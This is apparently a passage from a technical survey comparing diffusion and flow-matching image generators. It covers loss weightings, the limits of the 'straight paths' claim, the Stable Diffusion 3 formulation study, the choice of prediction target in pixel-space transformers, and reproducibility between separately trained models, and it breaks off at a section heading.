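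The equivalence also holds for other schedules. Gao and colleagues show that multiplying $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by a common factor at each time doesn't change the final DDIM image. The cosine schedule is the straight schedule with the intermediate images rescaled and the noise levels visited at a different pace. Either kind of model can also use a random or deterministic sampler after training, though many people associate random sampling with diffusion and deterministic sampling with flow matching.

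Zhou and colleagues used the equivalence to apply a distillation method designed for diffusion models to five flow-matching text-to-image models. These models have 0.6 to 12 billion weights and include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. The method worked on all five with one set of hyperparameters and without retraining the original models first.

The condition about Gaussian noise excludes some uses, because flow matching can also start from something else, such as blurred photographs that it turns into sharp ones. In those cases, its diffusion counterpart is a diffusion bridge, which connects two arbitrary distributions. *Diffusion Bridge or Flow Matching?* compares the two using the same model design and concludes that bridges are more reliable when the task is hard or training data are scarce.

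### The same errors with different weights

The losses look different, but they too measure the same errors. During training $z$ is fixed, so an error in the noise estimate implies an error in the image estimate, $\hat x-x=-(\sigma/\alpha)(\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)$. Subtracting this from the noise error gives the velocity error:

$$\hat u-u=\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\Big)(\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon).$$

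For the straight schedule the factor is $1/(1-t)$, and therefore

$$\|\hat u-u\|^2=\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}\,\|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon\|^2.$$

The flow-matching loss is the noise-prediction loss with a weight that depends on time $t$. An error at $t=0.5$ counts four times as much as it does in the unweighted loss, and an error at $t=0.9$ counts a hundred times as much.

How much a noise level counts also depends on how often training visits it. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, combine the two effects. They measure the noise level by $\lambda=\log(\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$, which is high for nearly clean images, and write every common diffusion loss as

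$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}} w(\lambda)\;\mathbb E\,\|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon\|^2\,d\lambda.$$

For flow matching with $t$ drawn uniformly, the share of draws per unit of $\lambda$ is $t(1-t)/2$. Multiplying by $1/(1-t)^2$ gives $t/(2(1-t))$, which is proportional to $e^{-\lambda/2}$. The table compares this weighting with others from Kingma and Gao's list, all scaled to equal 1 where image and noise are equally strong. At $\lambda=-4$ the noise is about 7.4 times as strong as the image, and at $\lambda=4$ the ratio is reversed.

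| Loss | $w(\lambda)$ | at $\lambda=-4$ | at $\lambda=0$ | at $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction, cosine schedule | $\mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)$ | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| $v$ prediction, cosine schedule | $e^{-\lambda/2}$ | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Flow matching, straight schedule | $e^{-\lambda/2}$ | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| EDM | $\mathcal N(\lambda;2.4,2.4^2)\,(e^{-\lambda}+0.25)$ | 2.07 | 1 | 0.28 |

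Flow matching weights noise levels in exactly the same way as $v$ prediction with a cosine schedule, a loss from the diffusion literature. This weighting only decreases as images get cleaner, and Kingma and Gao also prove that training with any such weighting amounts to maximizing a lower bound on the log-likelihood of images with added noise.

The noise schedule enters the integral only through its two endpoints, so its shape can't change the training objective. It does affect how efficiently the model trains, because training estimates the integral from random draws, and a schedule that rarely samples important noise levels raises the variance of the estimate. Kingma and Gao adjusted the schedule during training to reduce this variance, which often sped up training considerably. This is why Gao and colleagues call the weighting the most important part of the loss and the training schedule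 far less important.

With unlimited capacity and data, the weighting wouldn't matter either, because the ideal prediction at each noise level doesn't depend on how heavily that level is weighted. A real network uses the same parameters for all noise levels and can't be perfect at every one, so the weighting determines how its errors are distributed across them. Errors on very noisy images affect the broad layout of the result, and errors on nearly clean images affect fine detail.

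Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Training Flow Matching*. In every run, they trained the same U-Net from the same initialization to predict velocity, with $t$ drawn uniformly. They varied only the weight on the squared error of the predicted clean image.

| Weight at time $t$ | Corresponds to | FID |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-t)^2/t^2$ | plain noise loss | 3.71 |
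| $1/t^2$ | flow matching | 3.90 |
| $1/t$ | | 6.11 |
| $1/t^3$ | | 8.76 |
| 1 | plain clean-image loss | 10.29 |
| $1/(1-t)^2$, zero above $t=0.95$ | classical denoising | 116.18 |

The classical weighting emphasizes very noisy images, but U-Nets trained with it removed noise from images with 90% noise only about as well as those trained with the plain noise loss. With 5% noise, the U-Nets trained with the classical weighting were about 3 decibels less accurate. Gagneux and colleagues explain the success of the two best weightings by the standard statistical rule of weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance. When $z$ contains little noise, it almost determines the clean image, so the remaining uncertainty is small and errors there should count for more. For Gaussian data, the rule gives a weight that grows like $1/t^2$ as $t$ approaches 0, and both of the best weightings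 grow this way.

On CIFAR-10, the prediction target mattered much less. With the flow-matching weight, the FID was 3.90 when the model predicted velocity, 4.89 when it predicted the clean image and 6.30 when it predicted the noise. But when a transformer divides the image into large patches, the target can determine whether the model succeeds.

### Why "straight paths" is a misnomer

Flow matching's training examples lie on straight lines, each from one noise vector to one image, but the trained model doesn't follow those lines. Much of the method's popularity comes from the idea that it carries noise to data along straight paths, which would be valuable because a sampler could follow each one in a single step without error.

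In a data set of one-pixel images where half have the value $-1$ and half have $+1$, one line leads from every noise value to $-1$ and another to $+1$, so the lines cross. At a crossing, the network's input is the same for both lines, so it predicts the average. The ideal prediction is $\hat x=\tanh(\alpha z/\sigma^2)$. At $z=0.8$ and $t=1$, this gives $\hat x=0$ because pure noise contains no information about the image. A single step from there to $t=0$ ends at 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Two equal steps end at 0.66 and four at 1.00. With four steps, the pixel goes from 0.80 to 0.60, 0.49, 0.62 and finally 1.00, moving first towards the average of the data and then towards one of the two images.

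Gao and colleagues note that, in general, the flow-matching schedule gives straight paths only if the model predicts a single image with certainty. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) points out that even the true average velocity produces curved paths, so a better network wouldn't straighten them. *SlerpFlow* (2026) also reports significant curvature in trained rectified-flow models.

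For some data, a diffusion schedule gives straighter paths than the flow-matching schedule. If the data are standard Gaussian, a variance-preserving schedule leaves every starting value unchanged, while under the flow-matching schedule a value of 1 shrinks to 0.71 at the halfway point and then grows back to 1. Gao and colleagues found that the variance-preserving schedule gives straighter paths for widely spread data, and the flow-matching schedule does so for narrowly spread data.

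Rectified flow can straighten its paths with a procedure called reflow, which runs the trained model from many noise vectors, then trains again on straight lines between each vector and the image it led to. In the one-pixel example, every positive noise value is now paired with $+1$ and every negative one with $-1$, so the lines no longer cross and one step from 0.8 reaches $+1$. According to *Flow Straight and Fast*, paths are straight exactly when the lines don't cross, and repeated rounds of reflow make the paths straighter.

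Training a second time doesn't always make the paths perfectly straight. In *Setting Things Straight*, Pham, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when it does, assuming perfect training. For smooth data with a single peak, this depends on how much the density's curvature differs between directions, and for a mixture of round Gaussian clusters, on how far apart the centres are. The researchers also constructed data outside these limits for which the second model's paths remain curved.

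Reflow trains on generated images paired with the noise that produced them, instead of real images paired with random noise. This makes it a different training method, and its benefits don't come from the flow-matching loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rectified Diffusion* with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a noise-prediction model with a curved schedule. An earlier system, InstaFlow, had converted that model to flow matching before retraining it on matched pairs. Wang and colleagues retrained the original model on such pairs without converting it. After training on 8% as many images, their model already produced better one-step images than InstaFlow. They argue that few-step sampling needs the noise prediction to stay constant along each path, and that the path can be curved.

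### The Stable Diffusion 3 comparison

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), who developed the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3, ran the largest controlled comparison of these formulations in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They trained models with 61 formulations on each of two data sets, ImageNet and CC12M (a collection of captioned web images). They kept the architecture and optimizer the same and varied the schedule, the network output and the distribution from which training draws $t$.

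Plain rectified flow draws $t$ uniformly. Esser and colleagues suspected that intermediate times are the hardest, because near either end a simple average is close to the best prediction. So they tried logit-normal sampling, which draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ and applies the sigmoid function to get a time between 0 and 1. With $m=0$ and $s=1$, most draws fall in the middle. Drawing a time more often has the same effect on the loss as giving it more weight. With the weight at $\lambda=0$ set to 1, this sampling lowers the weight at $\lambda=-4$ from 7.4 to 2.4 and the weight at $\lambda=4$ from 0.14 to 0.04.

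They evaluated each formulation on two data sets with six sampler settings, with and without averaging the network's weights over training, for a total of 24 combinations. In each combination, they ranked the formulations by CLIP score and FID together. A formulation received rank 1 if no other beat it on both measures. They then removed the rank 1 formulations, gave rank 2 to the unbeaten ones among the rest, and so on. The table shows the average ranks over all 24 combinations, the ranks with five sampling steps, and the raw scores with 25 steps. The numbers in brackets are $m$ and $s$.

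| Formulation | Average rank | Rank, 5 steps | ImageNet CLIP | ImageNet FID | CC12M CLIP | CC12M FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow, logit-normal (0, 1) | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.250 | 45.78 | 0.224 | 89.91 |
| Rectified flow, logit-normal (1, 0.6) | 2.08 | 3.50 | 0.254 | 114.26 | 0.234 | 147.69 |
| Rectified flow, logit-normal (0.5, 0.6) | 2.71 | 8.50 | 0.256 | 80.41 | 0.233 | 120.84 |
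| Noise prediction, linear schedule | 2.88 | 4.25 | 0.245 | 48.42 | 0.222 | 90.34 |
| Plain rectified flow | 5.67 | 6.50 | 0.247 | 49.70 | 0.217 | 94.90 |
| $v$ prediction, cosine schedule | 9.17 | 12.25 | 0.244 | 50.74 | 0.209 | 97.87 |
| EDM, default setting | 15.58 | 20.25 | 0.236 | 63.12 | 0.200 | 116.60 |

These FIDs are not comparable with those of other studies, because Esser and colleagues computed them from CLIP features instead of Inception features and tested every model on COCO, regardless of which data set it was trained on.

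The raw scores are often close even where the ranks are far apart. Noise prediction with a linear schedule, the older recipe of latent diffusion models, has nearly twice the average rank of the winner, but its FID is only about 6% worse on ImageNet and 0.5% worse on CC12M. The published scores don't include margins for run-to-run noise, so the difference on CC12M may not be meaningful. Plain rectified flow had a slightly worse FID than the older recipe on both data sets. The straight schedule and the velocity loss therefore brought no advantage here until Esser and colleagues also changed how often training samples each noise level.

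The ranks can also obscure poor results. The logit-normal variant (0.5, 0.6) has the best CLIP score on ImageNet but an FID of 80.41. The variant (1, 0.6) has the best CLIP score on CC12M and an even worse FID, yet its average rank is second. This is possible because no other formulation can beat the one with the highest CLIP score on both measures, however bad its FID. A mean of $m=1$ shifts training towards very noisy images. This may help a model get the overall content of a prompt right but make the details less realistic, as one would expect if the weighting determines where the model makes errors.

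Plain rectified flow and $v$ prediction with a cosine schedule have the same weighting, so comparing them directly tests the equivalence. Their average ranks are 5.67 and 9.17, but their FIDs differ by only 2% on ImageNet and 3% on CC12M. Weighting doesn't explain everything, however. Esser and colleagues also trained a version of EDM with the same weighting as plain rectified flow, and its average rank was 13.04. Gao and colleagues describe the weighting of Stable Diffusion 3 as very similar to EDM's, yet the two formulations are at opposite ends of the table. EDM puts more weight on nearly clean images and also differs in its network output and schedule, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

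Tuning was also uneven. Rectified flow accounted for 40 of the 61 formulations (30 with logit-normal sampling), EDM for 17, and noise prediction for two. The default EDM setting came from earlier work, and the best EDM setting averaged 5.63, almost the same as plain rectified flow. As with the GAN losses, the gap between a default and a tuned setting was larger than most gaps between methods. Since a noise-prediction model could use the same weighting as the best formulation, a fairer test would have tuned the weighting for both.

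The results are mixed for Betker's thesis. Diffusion and flow matching have the same ideal solution, so models trained on the same data should converge as networks and training runs grow. But the weighting made a large difference at the model size Esser and colleagues tested, where ImageNet FIDs ranged from 44 to 114 among rectified-flow variants alone. They didn't repeat the comparison with larger models, so it's unclear whether these gaps shrink as models grow.

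### Equal optima, unequal speed

Even when two formulations have equivalent ideal solutions, they can differ in how quickly training approaches those solutions and in how well a sampler does with few steps. Esser and colleagues found that rectified flow generally lost less quality than other formulations when they reduced the number of steps. With 25 or more steps, only the logit-normal (0, 1) variant of rectified flow remained competitive with the older noise-prediction recipe. Larger models also lost less quality with fewer steps. Going from 50 steps to 5 lowered the CLIP score of a small model by 4.3% and that of their largest by 2.7%.

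Researchers comparing the speed of these models can easily confuse the effects of training with those of sampling. Gupta and Taiwade (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Fidelity*, trained a diffusion model and a flow-matching model on handwritten digits with the same U-Net of about 4.5 million weights. After ten sampling steps, the flow-matching model produced recognizable digits and the diffusion model produced pure noise. They concluded that flow matching is the better algorithm for cheap hardware. But they describe sampling the diffusion model with a random process that needs many small steps, and the flow-matching model with deterministic Euler steps. They could have sampled the diffusion model deterministically too, with DDIM, so their result may reflect the samplers more than the training.

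A larger gain in speed may require a loss function with a different optimum. *Contrastive Flow Matching* (2025) adds a term that pushes the flows for different images apart. It reports training up to nine times faster and good images with a fifth of the sampling steps. With this term, the optimal model no longer reproduces the data distribution exactly, so the method falls outside the equivalence between diffusion and flow matching.

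### What image models use now

Most recent text-to-image models use the flow-matching formulation. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes a growing shift towards it, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and SANA all use it. Their training recipes often resemble the one that performed best in the Stable Diffusion 3 comparison. For example, the October 2026 model in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) uses the straight schedule, logit-normal sampling with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and 50 Euler steps.

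FLUX.1 also uses logit-normal sampling and shifts the times according to the size of the image, as *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) explains. Esser and colleagues had introduced such a shift because large pictures need more noise. In a plain grey picture, one can estimate the shade by averaging over all pixels, and doubling the width and height halves the error of that estimate. To hide the picture equally well at $m$ pixels as at $n$, one replaces the time $t$ by

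$$t'=\frac{kt}{1+(k-1)t}, \qquad k=\sqrt{m/n}.$$

With $k=3$, the value they chose for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, $t=0.5$ becomes 0.75. Human raters strongly preferred images made with shifts above 1.5 but saw less difference between the higher values. The best weighting thus depends on the data, as Gao and colleagues had advised.

Researchers increasingly treat the old division between diffusion and flow matching as a set of separate choices. Ranganath and Singhal (2026) list four in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*: the path from noise to data, the quantity the network learns, the sampler, and the weighting together with numerical error. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) similarly describes the practical problem as now being to design the loss, the sampler and the network together so that a few steps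 produce a good image, rather than to choose between diffusion and flow.

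## Predicting the image or the noise: a choice that can decide success

A diffusion network can output the clean image, the noise or the velocity, and simple algebra converts any one of these into the other two. With a U-Net on CIFAR-10, the choice of output changed the FID by less than three points. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) found a setting where this choice determines whether the model is good or useless. They trained plain transformers directly on pixels, whereas most image transformers work on latents, which a separately trained network produces by compressing the images.

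### The capacity argument

The argument rests on the common assumption that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 numbers, but far fewer can describe it because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and edges continue. In a patch of Gaussian noise, the 768 values are independent, so no shorter description reproduces them. Noise therefore fills the whole space, and so does the velocity, because it contains the noise.

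The last premise is that the network has limited room for each patch. A transformer carries each patch from layer to layer as a vector of fixed width, which was 768 in Li and He's Base model. That vector must also hold the patch's position and what the network has computed about the rest of the picture. A network with too little room can keep the few numbers that describe the image and drop the rest, but then it can't output the noise it dropped.

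Suppose each image has two pixels that always share the same value, and a network can keep only one number per image. Let the true value be 0.6 and the noise 1.0 and −0.6, mixed in equal parts, so the noisy pixels are 0.8 and 0. Their mean, 0.4, contains all the information they hold about the image. Suppose the network keeps this mean and correctly estimates 0.6 for both pixels. If it has to predict the noise instead, its best estimate from the mean is 0.2 for both. Converting that back to an image gives (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.4 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second. These values are wrong because the conversion starts from the noisy pixels, and the network has lost the information needed to cancel the difference between them. Velocity prediction fails in the same way but less badly, giving 1.0 and 0.2.

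Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, turned this into a theorem. If the first layer reduces an image of $d$ numbers to $r$, the noise in the other $d-r$ directions is independent of everything the network receives. With $\sigma$ as the ratio of noise to image, the squared error of a noise predictor's implied image is at least

$$\sigma^2(d-r),$$

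however powerful the later layers are. For image prediction, the best possible error never exceeds the variance of the images. Applied to velocity prediction on the straight schedule, their formula gives a floor of $t^2(d-r)$, which stays finite as the image approaches pure noise, while the floor for noise prediction grows without limit.

An experiment on ImageNet tested the theorem using a first layer that compressed each patch from 768 numbers to 128. Where the noise was 19 times as strong as the image, the theorem implies that the noise predictor's error must be at least 300.833 per pixel value. The trained noise predictor had an error of 300.836, compared with 0.110 for the image predictor.

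### Nine combinations of output and loss

What a network outputs and what the loss measures are separate choices. One can let the network output an image, convert it to a velocity and compare that with the true velocity. Three outputs and three losses give nine combinations. Each comes down to a squared error on the network's own output, multiplied by a weight that depends on the time $t$ (0 for the clean image, 1 for pure noise):

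| Network output | Loss on the image | Loss on the noise | Loss on the velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | $1$ | $(1-t)^2/t^2$ | $1/t^2$ |
| Noise | $t^2/(1-t)^2$ | $1$ | $1/(1-t)^2$ |
| Velocity | $t^2$ | $(1-t)^2$ | $1$ |

Moving along a row changes only how much each noise level counts. Moving down a column keeps the quantity that the loss measures but changes what the network must produce. With image output and a velocity loss, for example, the training code computes

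$$\hat u = \frac{z-\hat x}{t},$$

so the noisy input $z$ reaches the result directly, without passing through the network.

The prediction target is hard to classify as method or architecture because it determines the loss formula but also acts like a fixed shortcut from input to output. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with a narrow first layer, the noise predictor had an FID of 412.11, the velocity predictor 177.20 and the image predictor 9.13. When they added the right multiple of the noisy input to the noise predictor's output, its FID fell to 9.15. The sum still predicted noise, but the network only had to output a rescaled clean image.

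### The spiral and the ImageNet test

Li and He first tested the argument on a toy problem. They took points on a two-dimensional spiral and placed them in a space of 2, 8, 16 or 512 dimensions, using a fixed random projection that the model wasn't given. The generator was a five-layer network, 256 units wide, and every version used the velocity loss. In two dimensions, the prediction target made little difference. At 16 dimensions, noise and velocity prediction worked poorly. At 512, twice the network's width, they failed completely, while image prediction still recovered the spiral.

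For the main experiment, they trained all nine combinations on ImageNet in two settings: 256 by 256 pixel images with patches of 16 by 16 (768 numbers each), and 64 by 64 images with patches of 4 by 4 (48 numbers each). In both settings, the transformer received 256 patches and had a width of 768, so the two networks differed only in their input and output layers. The table shows the FID after 200 passes through the data.

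| Loss on | 256 px: image output | 256 px: noise output | 256 px: velocity output | 64 px: image output | 64 px: noise output | 64 px: velocity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.12 |
| Noise | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 | 3.56 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Velocity | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |

With small patches, the loss matters more than the target. Switching from the image loss to the velocity loss improves the FID by more than 2 points, while the FIDs for the three targets under the velocity loss are within 0.17 of each other. With large patches, the target determines whether training succeeds, and noise and velocity prediction fail with every loss.

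Li and He also tried shifting training towards noisier or cleaner images, but the FID for velocity prediction stayed between 97 and 120. They compared training losses too, which is fair when both models use the velocity loss. The velocity predictor's loss was about 25% higher than the image predictor's, even though this loss measures error in velocity, which the velocity predictor outputs directly. It had therefore learned the training task less well, so the gap doesn't come from FID or the sampler.

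They searched for the best guidance strength and weight averaging for each model but list a single learning rate for all of them. Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain a gap this large, though, because the gap also appears with another optimizer and another kind of generator. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) trained one-step models with the Muon optimizer. At 64 pixels the two targets nearly tied, with FIDs of 3.80 for image prediction and 3.82 for velocity prediction. At 256 pixels, image prediction scored 9.56 and velocity prediction scored 164.89.

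Image prediction also works when each patch contains many more numbers than the network's width. With more modern transformer components, Li and He's Base model reached an FID of 4.37 at 256 pixels. When they enlarged the patches in proportion to the image, to 3,072 numbers at 512 pixels and 12,288 at 1,024, the FID rose only to 4.64 and 4.82, with nearly the same amount of computation. Compressing each 768-number patch to between 32 and 512 numbers in the first layer improved the FID by up to 1.3 points.

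### Which parts of the explanation hold up

The spiral experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Martin, Gagneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis* that it changes the amount of noise relative to the data along with the number of dimensions. Each added dimension adds noise while the spiral stays the same size, so the 512-dimensional version has 256 times as much noise relative to the data as the two-dimensional one. When they reduced the noise to keep this ratio fixed, the number of dimensions had little effect. When they kept 256 dimensions and changed only the noise strength, the ranking of the targets could reverse. Network width still mattered in their CIFAR-10 tests, where a narrower first layer favoured image prediction at every noise strength.

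The ImageNet test changed both image size and patch size. Gagneux and colleagues tested the two separately. With a U-Net on faces at 128 by 128 pixels, velocity prediction had an FID of 5.62 and image prediction 23.0, so large images alone don't cause the failure. They then kept the images at 32 by 32 pixels and gave a transformer increasingly large patches. Velocity prediction did better with the smallest patches (12.21 against 19.16) and much worse with the largest (322.08 against 79.11). A U-Net works on small neighbourhoods and has shortcuts that carry fine detail past its narrow middle, so it doesn't have to pass a whole patch through one vector. Even U-Nets did better with image prediction when there were few training images.

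Luo, Huang and Yao (2026), in *What kills v-prediction?*, object to the manifold premise itself. The ideal image prediction is an average of many possible pictures, which is usually blurry, so it need not lie on the manifold. They explain the failure by the room that noise takes up in the network. To test this, they sorted the directions in which patches vary from most to least variance and trained models on only the first $k$ of them, for both the images and the noise. These FIDs are without guidance:

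| Directions kept | 128 | 192 | 256 | 384 | 768 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity output | 33.99 | 36.49 | 38.75 | 47.41 | 149.07 |
| Image output | 35.01 | 37.56 | 39.58 | 40.83 | 40.39 |

Velocity prediction was slightly better than image prediction until directions with little image content were included. Those directions add almost nothing to a picture, but each adds as much noise as the most important direction. In the full-size velocity model, the hidden layers through much of the network retained enough information for a linear formula to reconstruct about 95% of the variation in the noisy input. The image predictor gradually discarded that information.

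Luo and colleagues then gave the noisy patch a separate path to a small decoder at the end of the network. Velocity prediction now worked, with an FID of 3.01 at Base size against 3.66 for Li and He's image predictor. At the largest size they tested, the scores were 1.79 and 1.86. This shows that the velocity target can be learned, but not that it is the better target, because their network has extra layers. *HyperDiT* (2026) likewise reports a lower final FID for velocity prediction in a pixel-space transformer that connects several image scales.

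### A test on a large text-to-image model

These experiments used small or class-labelled image collections. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the targets in a text-to-image model whose transformer has 6 billion weights. They started from Z-Image, a latent-space model trained to predict velocity, and continued training it to produce pixels in 16-by-16 patches. Both versions had the same starting weights, data, decoder, noise levels, velocity loss and sampler.

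The image predictor and the velocity predictor both converged. The image predictor scored better throughout training on GenEval and DPG, two benchmarks of how well pictures match their prompts, even though the starting weights came from a velocity predictor. Jiang and colleagues show this result only as curves and don't report repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They credit the pretrained weights with preventing the collapse that Li and He saw. That is plausible, but they didn't train a velocity predictor from scratch for comparison. The small convolutional decoder they used instead of Li and He's single linear layer may also have helped.

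The order of the training stages had a clearer effect. Jiang and colleagues trained the same transformer on more than 20 billion image–text pairs, once on latents and once on pixels. The pixel model performed worse throughout training. Starting with latents and then switching to pixels gave much better results than training a pixel model from scratch on the same budget. The final pixel model, after further training with larger patches, scored about the same as the original Z-Image (0.764 against 0.751 on GenEval) and took 4.6 seconds per image instead of 20.1.

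### What the equivalence proofs assume

The proof that the three targets are interchangeable assumes ideal predictions. It holds for trained networks only if they can represent the ideal prediction for each target about equally well. Li and He's velocity predictor could not represent its ideal prediction well enough, and Kang and colleagues' theorem shows that with a narrow first layer, no amount of training would have helped.

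Betker's thesis includes a similar condition, that the model has enough weights. But the number of weights is a poor measure of what these networks lacked, which was a path for the noise to reach the output. Li and He's Base model has about 131 million weights at 256 pixels. Nearly the same transformer worked with all three targets at 64 pixels, and with image prediction it worked on patches 16 times its own width.

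If the thesis is right, the gap between targets should at least shrink in larger models. Kang and colleagues removed the narrow first layer and widened their noise predictor from 768 to 896, which cut its FID from 404.03 to 93.11. Doubling the original width brought it to 54.71, still a poor score. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) compares predicting the clean latent with predicting velocity, with everything else matched. Clean prediction gave an FID of 2.70 against 6.56 at Base size, 1.47 against 2.12 at Large and 1.19 against 1.60 at Huge. The gap narrowed from 3.86 points to 0.41, but at the largest size clean prediction's FID was still about a quarter lower. *PixelART* (2026), a system that splits designs into layers, also found that velocity prediction converged in a wide network but remained about 2.5 decibels less accurate.

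In *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learns how to mix image and velocity prediction for each direction in which patches vary. One advantage of predicting velocity is that it avoids converting an image prediction into a velocity, which divides the error by $t$ and so magnifies small mistakes when the picture is nearly clean. Larger models shifted the mixture towards velocity, as expected if limited capacity is what favours image prediction. At Huge size, the learned mixture reached an FID of 1.81, compared with 1.82 for pure image prediction.

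## Separately trained diffusion models that draw the same picture

The comparisons so far rest mainly on FID, but two models can have the same FID and draw different pictures. Diffusion models can be compared more strictly by training two separately, giving both the same starting noise, and checking whether they draw the same picture. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) found that they often do, even when the models differ in architecture and training method.

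The test can use a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which needs only the score function at each noise level from the model. Two networks that had learned exactly the same score function would produce the same picture from the same starting noise, apart from small numerical errors. If their score functions differ slightly, their sampling paths may stay close or separate partway and end at different pictures. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step also works if both models receive the same noise.

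### Seven models trained on CIFAR-10

The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers seven models, all trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels.

| Model | Network | Noise process | Training | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPMv4 | U-Net | variance-preserving | standard | DPM-Solver |
| DDPMv6 | same U-Net as DDPMv4 | sub-variance-preserving | standard | general ODE solver |
| Multistagev1 | U-Net in three stages | variance-preserving | standard | DPM-Solver |
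| EDMv1 | U-Net | variance-preserving | standard | Heun solver |
| U-ViT | transformer | variance-preserving | standard | DPM-Solver |
| CT | same U-Net design as EDMv1 | variance-exploding | consistency loss | one step |
| Progressivev1 | U-Net | variance-preserving | distilled from another model | one step |

The variance-exploding process leaves the image at full strength and adds more and more noise, so Zhang and colleagues scaled up the starting noise for that model. The sub-variance-preserving process adds somewhat less noise at intermediate times than the variance-preserving process. A consistency loss trains the network to map any point on a sampling path directly to the path's endpoint.

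Zhang and colleagues used SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, to decide whether two pictures match. SSCD converts each picture into a vector, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The reproducibility score is the share of starting noises for which this similarity exceeds 0.6, estimated from 10,000 noise samples.

The least similar pair among the seven models scored 0.7, meaning that three in ten of their image pairs fell short of the threshold. Some of those images may still look alike, because earlier work found that pairs with a similarity above 0.4 look very similar. On a second measure, the share of image pairs whose pixels differ by less than 15 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255, the lowest value was 0.68. In a wider comparison of 20 models, every pair of models had a reproducibility score above 0.6. Scores were higher between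 models that had similar architectures, were distilled from similar teachers, or differed only in the sampler.

Some pairs of models nearly isolate the training method. EDMv1 and CT use the same U-Net design with different losses, and DDPMv4 and DDPMv6 use the same U-Net with different noise processes. Zhang and colleagues found that both changes had little effect on which picture a given noise sample produced. One would expect this of perfect models, because diffusion losses that differ only in their weighting or noise schedule have the same ideal solution. The experiment shows that real networks end up close to one another, but not that they are close to the ideal solution, which would be useless on a finite training set.

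### Copying the training set and generalizing from it

If the training images are $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the best possible prediction of the clean image behind a noisy image $z$ is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat x=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z-\alpha y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-\|z-\alpha y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The images closest to $z$ get the most weight. As the noise level $\sigma$ falls, the weight of the closest one approaches 1, so the sampler ends on a training image. A network that minimized its loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce training images.

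Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the U-Net and the number of CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. When the training set was small relative to the network, the models' pictures matched one another and the pictures computed from this formula. They call this the memorization regime. Agreement between the models fell as the training set grew, then returned once the set was large enough. The share of pictures with no close match in the training set rose along with it, so by then the models were agreeing on new pictures. This is the generalization regime, in which people normally use diffusion models.

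They also tested whether a model in the generalization regime can recover a distribution that is known exactly. They drew 50,000 pictures from a trained diffusion model, treated that model's distribution as the true one, and trained a second model with the same architecture on those pictures. The two models produced matching pictures from 80% of starting noises.

Two models trained on the same images can produce matching pictures because both copy their training images or because both generalize in the same way. To separate these explanations, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, removed near-duplicates from CelebA, divided the faces into sets with no image in common, and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million weights on each set. With up to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own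 training images, so the two models drew different faces. With 1,000 images, the results looked like distorted training images. With 100,000, the two models drew nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images. The result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller convolutional network. In one example, however, the two models followed similar paths until about halfway and then arrived at different faces.

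The sampler in most of these experiments adds fresh noise at every step, and sharing that noise between two models mattered more to the similarity of their pictures than sharing the starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the published face models in 100 trials. The cosine similarity between the two models' pictures averaged 0.91 when they shared the added noise and 0.02 when they did not. When they shared the added noise, using different starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89.

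The settings that Kadkhodaie and colleagues list help explain why. If the network identifies the noise correctly, each step removes 1% of it and adds enough new noise that the total falls by only 0.1%. After 500 steps, the total noise is still at 61% of its original strength, but less than 1% of the starting noise is left, so nearly all the remaining noise is new. But the agreement doesn't depend on this sampler. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two networks, each on 20,000 small bedroom pictures, and sampled them without added noise. The networks again produced nearly identical pictures.

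### How mean and covariance fix much of the picture
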